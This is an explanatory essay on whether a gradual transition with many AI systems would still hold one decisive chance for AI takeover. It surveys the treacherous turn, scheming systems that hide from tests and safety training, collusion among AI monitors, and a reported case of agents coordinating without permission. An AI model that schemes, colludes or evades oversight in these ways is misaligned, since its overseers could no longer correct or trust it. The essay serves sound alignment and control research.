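# Whether a gradual transition with many AI systems would contain one decisive opportunity for takeover

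## The question and the people who disagree about it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for more than a decade about whether and how AI systems could take control of the world from humanity. One familiar argument is that at some point an AI system will be able to take over if it tries, and that its developers will have seen it behave well only while it was too weak to succeed. They will therefore have learned little about what it does once it can. Critics answer that there need not be such a point if AI systems gain power slowly and that power is spread across many systems with many owners. Pessimists reply that AI systems could act together, or that one could suddenly pull ahead of the others, and that either would create such a point.

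In one scenario, a laboratory finishes training an AI system so far ahead of everything else that it could immediately defeat all opposition, though no such system existed a month earlier. The laboratory knows how the system behaves only from weaker versions of it, or from tests in which it had no real chance of winning. In a more gradual scenario, thousands of AI systems from rival firms write software, manage freight, trade shares and draft policy, and firms and ministries give them a little more responsibility every year. Some of them misbehave, and their owners notice and retrain them, sometimes with the help of a competitor's system. At this point none of them could defeat everyone alone, and it is hard to say when, if ever, all of them together could.

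The difference matters because engineers usually make a system safe by testing it, using it under slightly harder conditions, and repairing what breaks. An AI developer can do the same as long as people are still able to make repairs after every failure. The laboratory with a system capable of takeover can't rely on this method, because good behaviour must carry over in one step from tests in which the system could not take over to a world in which it could. If no opportunity for takeover ever arises, developers never face that untested situation.

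The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, argues in *The Problem* that developers will have to solve many problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) on the "first critical try". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to mark a point of no return. Without such a divide, he thinks, a step-by-step approach to alignment could remain useful.

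### The terms

An AI system defects when it acts to gain or keep power against the will of the people it should serve. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Most conceivable defections fall far short of takeover. For example, an AI agent that copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown has defected, but its developer may find and delete the copy within hours.

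A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an agent, or a set of agents, would succeed at takeover if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the phrase standard in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A member of the online reading group behind Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) paraphrased his version as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the level required changes over time, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might no longer be enough. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may also have to withstand every later attack. Humans could hold such an advantage too. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the phrase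 for a state or other actor that builds superintelligence first, keeps it under control and can then easily neutralize its rivals. The dispute described here is about AI systems holding the advantage themselves.

An advantage of this sort could last for years. It begins to matter at the decisive defection opportunity, which is the first time defection would probably succeed and nobody could undo it. From then on, an AI system that had only pretended to cooperate could safely stop pretending.

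Bostrom calls that change of behaviour the treacherous turn, and illustrates it with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. Companies automate cars, trains and military drones. There are accidents, but they become rarer as the systems get smarter, so people draw the reasonable-looking conclusion that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds that it behaves excellently and lets it out. The system had cooperated while it was weak, and more so as it grew smarter, but once it is strong enough it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own goals.

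Bostrom warns against reading this scenario too narrowly, as one in which an AI system behaves well only to survive. A system might accept its own shutdown if it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction so that the engineers who examine the failure draw the wrong conclusion and trust the next system more. A system may also have no plan at first. In another of his examples, a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy does so by being useful, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it goes ahead and nobody can stop it; otherwise, it may hide the idea until it does. The system need not grow strong quickly in any of these cases, but its strength must eventually pass the level at which resistance fails, and it must be able to tell, at least roughly,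 when that has happened.

A world is unipolar if one agent holds dominant power, and multipolar if several agents hold comparable power. Early discussion focused mostly on the unipolar case. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) summarizes what it calls Bostrom's first mover thesis, that the first superintelligence could turn its head start into a decisive strategic advantage and then become a "singleton", a single agent in ultimate control. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), observes that most talk about AI assumed a singleton until recently. He contrasts this with a future in which many AIs have roughly equal power, either in some sort of equilibrium or at least for a long time.

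The number of AI systems does not settle whether there would be one decisive opportunity for takeover. Ten thousand copies of one model may behave like a single agent, because they share weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour) and so tend to make the same choice. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs of merely human ability could together defeat humanity if their total population and resources quickly came to rival those of human civilization. He also considers the objection that companies and governments with their own AI would balance one another. Whether they would depends on how the systems behave towards each other.

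### Speed, concentration and irreversibility

People who argue about a decisive opportunity are often arguing about different questions: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether one agent or many hold power over the world, and whether there is a point of no return, after which humans can no longer regain control. The answers don't have to go together, though it is easy to assume that a fast transition would be unipolar and irreversible and a slow one multipolar and recoverable.

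Take speed and concentration. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a race between two power-seeking AI systems. Each goes through a "takeoff", which lasts from its creation until it is running freely and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Write T for takeoff time, A for the time the leader then needs to mount an attack, D for the time the follower needs to mount a defence, and L for the follower's lag behind the leader. The leader strikes before the follower can defend itself if

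T + A < L + T + D.

The takeoff time, T, appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving A < L + D, so the leader prevails if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. The result is the same whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its probability falls to about 0.3%. In this model, a slow transition can therefore still end with one dominant system if the leader is far enough ahead, and a very fast one can end with several.

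This result comes from a simple model and depends on the assumption that both systems' takeoffs last equally long. Speed can also matter in another way, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attack and defence times to shrink if systems are already very advanced when takeoff ends.

A loss of control could be irreversible without being sudden. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined a chess game between a grandmaster and a machine at one move a year. The human loses a pawn, then some space, then a piece. Nothing sudden or surprising happens, but at some point the game is lost. The example shows only that slow defeats are possible, and the participant recognized that chess players have to follow the rules. People who saw themselves losing influence over decades could change the rules while they still had enough influence to do so.

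Concentration and irreversibility can occur separately. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which humans have permanently lost their influence, even though no AI system dominates and none has plotted with the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think multipolar outcomes are on balance safer for humanity, but they allow that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict among AI systems. Conversely, a single firm could own every leading AI system in the world and still be able to switch all of them off.

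The three questions are separate but not independent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in the same reading group that very fast changes in capability could well produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% after an abrupt change in which resources matter. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A commenter on *The Problem* roughly estimated that AI takeover would be three times less likely if people had three years to work on near-human systems before anything plainly superhuman appeared. This is one person's judgement, but it shows why discussions of decisive moments so often turn to speed.

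Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has complained that some audiences mistake his argument for a claim about sudden takeoffs or about a single dominant AI. In a comment on Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he said he knew of no wording that prevented this.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold that anyone who builds superintelligence must pass through a decisive point. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "Before" for the period when a misaligned AI could not defeat humanity and "After" for the period when it could. It applies this division to a group of superintelligences as well as to a single one. Nobody can test an AI system under the conditions of After and survive a bad result, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should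 build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, expects failures to grow gradually and visibly. In his review of the book, he argues that capabilities have risen continuously so far and that different skills will pass the human level at different times, so a tendency to act covertly would show up in real accidents well before any system could kill everyone. He grants that humanity might see many such warnings and act on none of them, and that AI models deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure would be able to cause arbitrary damage if they all turned malicious at once.

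Kulveit and colleagues think humans may lose control without any decisive act. In their scenario, firms, states and audiences replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

These positions differ in more than how worried they are. Barak and Kulveit's group both assume incremental progress, but only Barak takes much comfort in it. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept smooth progress and many AI systems without giving up their conclusion. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad school, which they call the replacement doctrine, whose members expect AI to automate a great deal of work but leave states and markets recognizably in place. Members of this school hardly enter the dispute, because they see neither a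 decisive moment nor a slow loss of control as a serious prospect.

### What evidence bears on the dispute

Researchers cannot give a present-day AI system a real chance to take over the world and observe what it does, so the evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different parts of the dispute. Mathematical models of conflict show when a small gain in relative power greatly increases the chance of winning, and models of deterrence show when rivals would stop an AI system that defects, but both depend on assumptions that nobody has measured for AI. History offers cases of slow shifts in power, some of which ended in a sudden seizure of control. Benchmark records can show whether capabilities in particular domains improve smoothly or jump. Experiments with several AI systems let researchers observe whether the systems report or cover for one another, and incidents outside the laboratory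 provide examples of behavior that no experimenter planned. Figures on delegation measure how much people already hand over to AI systems. Surveys and forecasts record what informed people believe, and although they are weaker evidence than the rest, they help show where those people disagree.

Barak's view is testable. He expects that if AI systems are becoming harder to control, their failures will visibly grow in size. In the discussion under his review, he also asked what evidence from current systems would change the pessimists' expectations. One commenter named near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, but admitted that even this would probably not change their overall view. Another commenter said that failures were already growing, and that developers were responding with one-off patches that left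 the underlying problem unsolved.

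## Does gradual progress still leave one step that cannot be tested?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, however slowly AI systems improve. They argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and at more length in its online supplement, which the communications team at MIRI assembled to answer common questions and to give background that the book could do without. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

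1. Developers have to align an AI system Before, while it is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction.
2. The alignment then has to hold After, when the system, or a set of systems, could win if it tried.
3. No test that developers can run Before gives a system a real option to win.
4. Nobody understands AI well enough to get alignment right without such a test.

If all four premises are true, anyone who builds superintelligence with roughly today's knowledge is risking everyone's life on an untested design. The first two are hard to dispute, as long as After arrives at some point. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

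Yudkowsky and Soares give an example for the third premise in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. As a trial, you make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power. He may behave well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, whereas a real dictator can send the army to frighten parliament and then "oversee" the next election. You can't tell from the trial whether Bob behaved well because he is decent or because he is careful.

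Developers could try to get around this by convincing a weak AI that it has a decisive advantage and training it not to use that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled. Being told about a weapon is also quite different from building a weapon or an escape route and understanding it in detail. Developers could also try to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of AI cognition that nobody had yet tested on an AI with such an opportunity, and the AI's internals would probably change as it became a superintelligence or built smarter successors. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, because that plan would also have to work the first time.

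The fourth premise is that AI researchers lack the robust tools and strong theory that Yudkowsky and Soares think are needed to get things right on the first try. They accept that engineers sometimes manage this, as some designers of space probes have. They also warn that a theory can have an excellent record and still fail. In a hypothetical case, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, and promise to destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics, which predicts superbly in a thousand areas, and ask for permission to launch. The theory breaks down at speeds near that of light, and a regulator would have to refuse permission because of small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, since these are the only warnings.

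This is a good example of a theory failing outside the range where people have checked it, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. A commenter under Barak's review pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions change in both examples, and we can't tell from them which one would be more like the moment when AI systems first have a real chance to take over.

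### Barak's sequence of models

In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky argued that people can learn from failures in Before, but nobody would survive to learn from those in After. Moving smoothly from one period to the other, he wrote, "does not change the need to generalize across them".

Barak replied that the Bob example leaves out almost everything that would happen in between. People would give each of many generations of Bobs work with real consequences. One would do an intern's job, later ones would work as junior and then senior staff, and some would manage teams of other Bobs. Eventually a Bob might become the actual mayor of a town, then run a province, and then a country. For the pessimists' story to work, every Bob along the way would have to seem perfectly helpful and hide its intentions without fail, even while Bobs were still unreliable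 at everything else.

Barak also considers a sequence of models M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last, with no clear point at which one becomes superintelligent. He thinks it unlikely that some model Mₙ would begin to pursue its own goals covertly, care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and therefore wait until Mₙ₊ₖ could act. He expects any change in models' tendency to act covertly to be continuous from one generation to the next, so he thinks researchers would see the tendency early. If things were going badly, he would expect the harm from AI to grow roughly exponentially, as capabilities have.

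Barak doesn't think of takeover as a single event either, since it would require several skills, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, that AI systems probably won't acquire at the same time. In hacking alone, he expects them to match a top human expert of 2025 first, then a top team, and then the best-equipped states. He bases this on measurements by METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In 2025, he read these measurements as showing that task length was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, there would be sizeable gaps between these levels, and human defenders would be using AI too.

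Barak is also unsure what an AI system would have to control to count as having taken over. Controlling the United States would surely be enough. Controlling North Korea might be, since most countries would rather leave a hostile government there than risk a nuclear confrontation. Controlling a company that kept growing might be enough too. An AI system that already ran a decent-sized company could start pursuing its own goals, but Barak reads Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that it would keep hiding those goals so that a successor could take over the whole world.

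Barak takes one kind of threshold seriously, recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains its own successor without human help. If training one model takes N computing operations, and that model can train a more intelligent one with c × N operations, where c is less than 1, then each round needs less computation than the one before. If c is one half and the first round takes eight months, the next takes four, then two, and so on, so the whole series would finish within sixteen months. Barak pointed out that even this would not happen in a split second, and in late 2025 he saw no sign that AI was heading that way. He expected AI help with research to go mostly into maintaining the existing rate of progress.

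### Learning from A, B and C about D

One commenter asked Barak whether he hoped to learn about problem D by solving problems A, B and C. Problem D is an AI system that tries to take over once it is smart enough to succeed. A, B and C are problems developers can already study, such as users talking a model out of its safety rules, or a model resisting changes to its goals. The commenter thought that anyone who wants to build superintelligence this way has to argue that the methods for A, B and C are very likely to work on D. Otherwise, in the commenter's view, they are like a football team that has only trained and is about to play its first match.

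Barak rejected the comparison. He said that researchers would go from problems A₁ through Aₙ to the next one, Aₙ₊₁, and that there was no single match day, because people were already using models in the real world and kept giving them more to do.

These two descriptions can both be true. Two successive models could differ only slightly in skill and in the jobs people give them, yet a takeover attempt by the first could fail and one by the second succeed. Another commenter suggested that probability is what would change continuously in such a case, with each more powerful model having some chance of being the one that can take over. The commenter compared this to exponential growth, where a process dies out if its growth factor is slightly below one but grows without limit if the factor is slightly above one. There might be a band of capability in which an attempt could go either way, but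 the commenter expected it to be narrow and thought a new model might skip it entirely.

Tests inside that band would be the most informative, but also the most dangerous. A third commenter gave an example, with invented numbers, of an AI system whose estimate of its own chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and which attempts a takeover only when that estimate reaches some threshold. A very cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it makes its attempt on day 18, with a real chance of 18%, instead of on day 23. The commenter thought this would probably go badly. The company would not know the system's threshold, or whether the system decides in this way at all. It might not be able to read the system's estimate, and experts would disagree about the real chance. Each experiment would carry a serious risk of takeover, and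 the company might learn only how to delay the next attempt by a few days.

Another commenter told Barak that he seemed to accept the need to generalize and to argue only that developers could do it. The commenter doubted that they could, because current methods seem to make failures rarer without limiting how bad a failure can be. If that is right, a large failure could come without many small ones before it. Barak wasn't sure he understood the point, and repeated that he expected many bad outcomes well before extinction.

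Another commenter preferred to replace the idea of a single chance with that of a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. In this account, developers align one superintelligence, and a year later they have to align a smarter one. They have had time to improve their methods, but their earlier success doesn't help them if they fail. If they succeed, they have to do it again the following year.

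I think this version of the argument is better than the original because it allows for learning. It also makes it clearer that Barak's optimism depends on safety methods improving quickly enough from one generation to the next, which gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation carries a 2% risk of an unrecoverable failure. Over twenty generations, the total risk is about one in three. If the risk starts at 2% but halves with every generation, the total stays below 4% no matter how many generations there are.

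### Whether the warnings would come

Barak's reply also depends on people seeing the failures. He thought they would, partly because there will be many copies of each model, from several companies. Even if every copy correctly calculated whether to escape, some might get caught. A co-author of his research on scheming (an AI system hiding its aims from its developers while it pursues them) doubted that failures would stay visible. As models get better at recognizing tests, and developers train directly against the misbehaviour they see, the observed rate of misbehaviour may fall to zero, which would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained.

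Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked whether Barak would change his mind if all scheming systems were allies, so that an early one would willingly wait for a later one to take over. He broadly agrees that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but he gave an example in which it would be very hard. Suppose that every schemer above capability level X can reliably hide, and AI systems can collectively take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work up to Y.

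The schemers that researchers catch may also differ in important ways from those that hide well. Schemers just below X would be more similar to the ones that hide well, but researchers would miss many of them. If a training method seemed to remove the scheming, researchers couldn't be sure whether it had worked or just made the system slightly better at hiding. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He suggested that researchers might deliberately create schemers that don't share goals with other AI systems, because these would have more reason to take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study. He still expected useful results from current and upcoming models, although one result might be that the problems get worse with scale and nobody has a good solution.

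Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but expected it to be fast. He did not expect that, before one AI system succeeded in taking over, another would scheme against its developer, take over a data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders, and then get caught and shut down. If he expected several such near misses, he would think people had several chances to learn to control systems that strong. He asked Barak for examples of failures that would come before the first unrecoverable one and resemble it closely enough to help prevent it.

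Barak answered mainly by disputing the speed of progress in *AI 2027*. He expected several companies to release models in quick succession, each only modestly different from the last and, if researchers did their job, better aligned. Kokotajlo replied that alignment tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each generation might only appear better aligned. Barak gave no examples in that exchange, which leaves a gap in his case, because a series of small failures is useful only if it teaches people something about the large one. The incidents of 2026 can at least help test his prediction that failures would grow visibly.

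### Collier's criticism

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the book's case depends on a sudden leap in capability, which it never defends. In her view, the claim that humanity gets only one shot relies on the hidden assumption that present AI systems are so different from superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, we will have more than one shot.

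Much of this disagreement is about Sable, the AI system in the book's fictional takeover story. Its developer, Galvanic, lets it think for sixteen hours overnight using several new techniques. Sable develops a way of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't catch, and works out how to escape. In a discussion of her review, Collier called this a story about a discontinuity. One commenter disagreed, because earlier models in the story had already had thoughts about avoiding retraining, and real training runs often combine several advances at once. Another thought Collier had a point, because Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and defeats its overseers at the same moment. The same commenter added that oversight could also fail without a leap in capability. For example, someone with no sense of humour might supervise an earnest model well until it learned sarcasm, and then misread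 it without noticing.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, opened that discussion with a long reply to Collier. He compared superintelligence to a killer asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. What we have learned from existing spacecraft is relevant, but we still get only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms thinks Yudkowsky would call present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. He was unsure whether the first dangerous system would be much like current models, since it might be the first to invest heavily in scheming. That uncertainty worried him, but he didn't think the one-shot argument depended on it.

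Collier replied that Harms had assumed too much about superintelligence. She saw no reason to think that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. The biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI system could do the kind of bioengineering that takeover stories involve without many slow experiments in the real world. She expected a wide range of capability in which AI systems outperform human experts but can't take over singlehandedly. She thought the outcome in that range would depend on how people, with AI systems of their own, responded. She would have accepted that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's book set out to show that it certainly would. Harms agreed that the book doesn't establish certainty.

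Another critic in the same discussion went further and denied that there would be any special system to get right. The critic imagined genetic engineering gradually producing people who are smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else. These people might come to hold most positions of power through ordinary careers and elections, although at some point they could also have staged a coup. No generation of them would be "the superhuman" that society had to get right on its first try. A defender of the book replied that the argument applies, at any level of intelligence, to any attempt in which a failure of alignment would make humanity lose control of the world. To escape the argument, the defender said, a critic has to claim that people could contain every failure, at every level of capability. Someone else warned that a gradual transition could pass the point of no return long before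 anyone noticed, as economies came to depend on AI and stopping it became more expensive.

### A first time and an unfamiliar first time

Barak accepts that AI systems may become too powerful to correct, and that developers have to align them before then. He doesn't claim that any earlier test would give a system a real option to win. He rejects the fourth premise, at least as a forecast, because he thinks developers who have watched many generations of models fail could know enough to align such systems by then. Collier also rejects that premise as a certainty, and doubts that superintelligence must bring about After. The critic with the genetic engineering example denies the assumption behind the second premise, that some system will eventually be beyond correction. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares. They can accept continuous progress, but they doubt that it will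 produce failures similar enough to the fatal one, or leave enough time to study them.

Much of the confusion comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that there will be a first time when AI systems could take over, which is almost trivially true if they ever become able to, however slow progress is. The second is that this first time will be so different from what came before that earlier lessons fail. This is a claim about how AI systems work, and it could be false even if the first is true. Harms's asteroid is an example of a first time that might be quite familiar. Collier is right that continuous progress weakens the second claim, but such progress doesn't give anyone a second attempt after a takeover.

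With gradual progress, the first dangerous system would probably have similar abilities and internals to the model before it, but we still wouldn't have seen how a system behaves when it could win. How much that matters depends on why the earlier systems behaved well. Suppose Bob runs a town honestly and is then put in charge of the capital. He will probably stay honest if he is an honest man, but probably not if he behaved well only because the townspeople could beat him up. Giving him a slightly larger town each year helps only if a dishonest Bob would sometimes slip up and get caught.

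## From one AI system to many: four ways AI systems could be able to take over

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their argument to any AI system, or set of AI systems, that could win if it tried. But people would have to guard against one system that can win alone differently from a thousand that can only win together. In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided decisive strategic advantages into four types, according to how many AI systems have to act and how closely they have to act together. He revised parts of this account in February 2025.

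### The four types

An AI system has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI system. For example, a system might escape from its developer, copy itself onto servers around the world and improve itself faster than anyone can respond. Once a system is in this position, the only other thing that has to go wrong is for it to try to take over.

Carlsmith thinks that people may well be able to avoid unilateral advantages by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each single system, and that they should aim to. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But slightly weaker systems will already exist by then, the superintelligence's developer may have put them to work on security and monitoring, and rival firms' systems will be improving too. Still, his best guess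 in 2025 was that even a minimal superintelligence could easily hack past the best existing efforts to contain it.

A set of AI systems has a coordination advantage if they are able to work together and would succeed at takeover if they did. Suppose one system writes the software for a country's power grids, a second checks that software for hidden back doors, and a third guards the networks. The first can do little harm while the other two do their jobs, but the three together might be able to do almost anything. A takeover would still require every system whose help is necessary to be willing, and they would have to coordinate successfully. Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others.

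A short-term correlation advantage exists if humans would lose control when a set of AI systems all sought power within a short time, even without coordinating. For example, the best model at one company might defect, and when people turn to another company's model for help, that model might defect too. The systems have no joint strategy, and Carlsmith admits that calling this a strategic advantage stretches the term.

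Without coordination, AI systems would be very unlikely to all defect at the same instant. If defecting within a few days or weeks of each other is enough, the chance is higher, because several things could push many systems to act at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could weaken human defences and make an attempt more attractive to all of them. One system's visible attempt could also set off others, which might hope for a share of the gains or fear being worse off once people have caught the first. Paul Christiano describes a case in which a few automated systems fail during a local crisis, their failures make the crisis worse, and more systems fail as a result. Carlsmith considers this short-term correlation harder to avoid than coordination, since cutting off communication between the systems isn't enough to prevent it.

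With a long-term correlation advantage, the defections can be spread over a long period and humans still lose control. One system might escape and copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated system might do the same elsewhere six months later. If people haven't dealt with the first by then, they have two to deal with. Carlsmith thinks this type is easier to avoid than short-term correlation, because people have more time to notice and correct each defection. It would also be more dangerous, since the systems wouldn't need to act at nearly the same time.

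The longer people take to contain one defection, the further apart two defections can be and still cause a loss of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each defect once at a random moment within the same five years, and that people lose control only if the second defection comes before they have contained the first. The chance of losing control is about 0.8% if containment takes a week and 19% if it takes six months. These figures assume that the two defections are independent. A crisis that prompted both systems to defect in the same week would remove most of the benefit of containing a defection within a week.

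### Does adding more AI systems remove the problem or move it?

An obvious way to prevent a unilateral advantage is to have other AI systems watch the most powerful one. Carlsmith's worry is that this may just replace one type of advantage with another. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI agent, A, so powerful that people can keep it from having a unilateral advantage only by using other powerful AI agents, B, C and D.
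2. If B, C and D stopped restraining A and joined it, whatever remained on the human side would be too weak to stop them.
3. So A, B, C and D would succeed if they all tried to take over together.

Carlsmith thinks the first step is likely to come true if AI development continues unabated, and more likely than one system having a unilateral advantage. He gives several reasons. You might need a superintelligence in charge of your network security to defend against a superintelligent hacker. If you can't understand an AI assistant's work, you might need another AI that can in order to supervise it. A country that faces an army run by AI might need one of its own. Each of these measures makes people safer from any single system but more dependent on the systems as a group.

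Even so, the argument doesn't establish that A, B, C and D have a coordination advantage, because the three steps show that they would win if they coordinated without showing that they could coordinate. Fifty prisoners could overpower five guards by rushing them all at once, but prisoners in separate cells may have no way to agree on when. Similarly, B might see only small pieces of A's work and have no private channel to A. Carlsmith recognizes this gap, and also notes that systems can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages, if each can predict well enough what the others will do.

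Eric Drexler, who has long written about using powerful AI safely, thinks the gap is wide. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion tends to get harder as the systems' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and more adversarial, as with auditors, competitors and fault-finding teams. Adding more systems can make it harder still. He therefore rejects the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude unless they are already aligned. His argument is strongest for question-answering systems, his main case, because users can decide what each one sees and whom it answers. Agents that work together for months are harder to keep apart, and Carlsmith doubts that people could reliably do this with highly superintelligent agents in settings people don't understand.

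AI systems that are able to coordinate also may not want to. Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts a coordinated takeover has to explain why the systems would find it in their interest, since a deal between AIs with different goals will often leave each of them with less. They might do better by cooperating with people who kept a real share of power. This argument needs a fuller analysis of the incentives to join or resist a defector.

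Even if A, B, C and D can't coordinate, people may be unable to cope if all four defect separately in the same month. Keeping the systems apart makes this less likely but not impossible.

### Ways to depend less on AI agents

The first step of the argument wouldn't apply if people could restrain A without relying on B, C and D. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems that aren't agents, or that care only about the task in front of them, could do some of this work. Looking for back doors in code or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious doesn't seem to require long-term plans. People could also use ordinary technology, such as locks, which has no motives and which they can check for themselves.

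Human effort would also help, because people start out with the existing infrastructure and institutions. In Carlsmith's more exotic scenarios, these people might include emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of human brains. All of this would be easier if technology favoured defence, letting a weaker defender hold off a stronger attacker. Good encryption, for example, is easy to use and can be practically impossible to break. But people would need a similar advantage in every area where a defector could do irreversible harm, and there is no guarantee that technology will provide it.

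Limits on communication between AI systems would address the missing step instead. People could monitor or block messages between systems. Carlsmith thinks this may be an important defence when systems are only somewhat more capable than humans. However, Redwood Research wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in separate training and evaluation runs had coordinated for several weeks without permission, so people can't assume that running systems separately will stop them from coordinating.

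Together, these measures could delay and reduce people's dependence on AI agents, though Carlsmith still finds that dependence worryingly hard to avoid. In 2025 he put more weight on a broader idea, the global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition when its control of its own future depends on AI systems choosing not to seek power, on people's active efforts to keep them from succeeding, or on both. This can be true even if no AI system could take over today, for example if one would gain a unilateral advantage should its developer's security fail. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to such a condition.

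AI systems may never take over, even if people are vulnerable to it. Carlsmith compares the situation to running a scientific experiment near a supervolcano. The experiment must not set off an eruption, but it might not have done so whatever precautions the scientists took. Similarly, the training methods developers already use might produce AI systems that have no interest in taking over. And if a takeover attempt has only a small chance of success, people will probably survive it and can then learn from it.

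### How to count AI systems

The distinction between the unilateral and coordination types depends on what counts as one system, and Carlsmith has changed his mind about this. In 2024 he treated a group of AIs as a single agent if they had a common origin and worked toward the same outcomes in the world. A million copies of a model with a shared goal would be one agent, along with any successor the model had trained to have that goal. Two models from different companies would be separate agents even if their goals happened to be alike, and so would copies of one model that each wanted power for themselves.

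In 2025 Carlsmith proposed a simpler definition, which counts each copy of a model's weights as one AI. Under this definition, a million copies that take over together would be a million AIs with a coordination advantage, whereas his earlier definition might have counted them as one agent with a unilateral advantage. He admits that the new definition also has odd results. For example, a single chatbot conversation may involve several copies of the same weights, though the user would naturally think of it as talking to one system. He would also still be inclined to call a takeover unilateral if one copy escaped and then made the others.

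He considers three other facts more important than the number of AIs: how easily they can coordinate, how much they would want to, and how likely they are to be misaligned together. On all three, copies of one model are usually more worrying than models from rival companies. Copies are more likely to share long-term goals, and if one is misaligned, the rest probably are too. They are correlated systems, likely to make the same choice even if they never communicate. But two copies can still behave differently if one is managing a warehouse and the other is reading a plea for help.

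An example with invented numbers shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose a takeover needs the models of five companies, and each model has a 20% chance of being misaligned enough to join in. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five models are misaligned enough is about one in 3,000. If the companies use such similar methods that their models are either all misaligned or all safe, the chance is one in five, so having five companies gives no more protection than having one.

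Daniel Kokotajlo expects the number of distinct models to be small, because large data centres and training runs have such an advantage over small ones. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagined one to five companies, each with one to three leading AIs running in a million copies. That would leave "basically 10 minds", he said, whose values would decide what armies of robots do and what people read on their phones. Millions of people could instead develop AI gradually on their own hardware, but he thinks this would require early regulation and international coordination.

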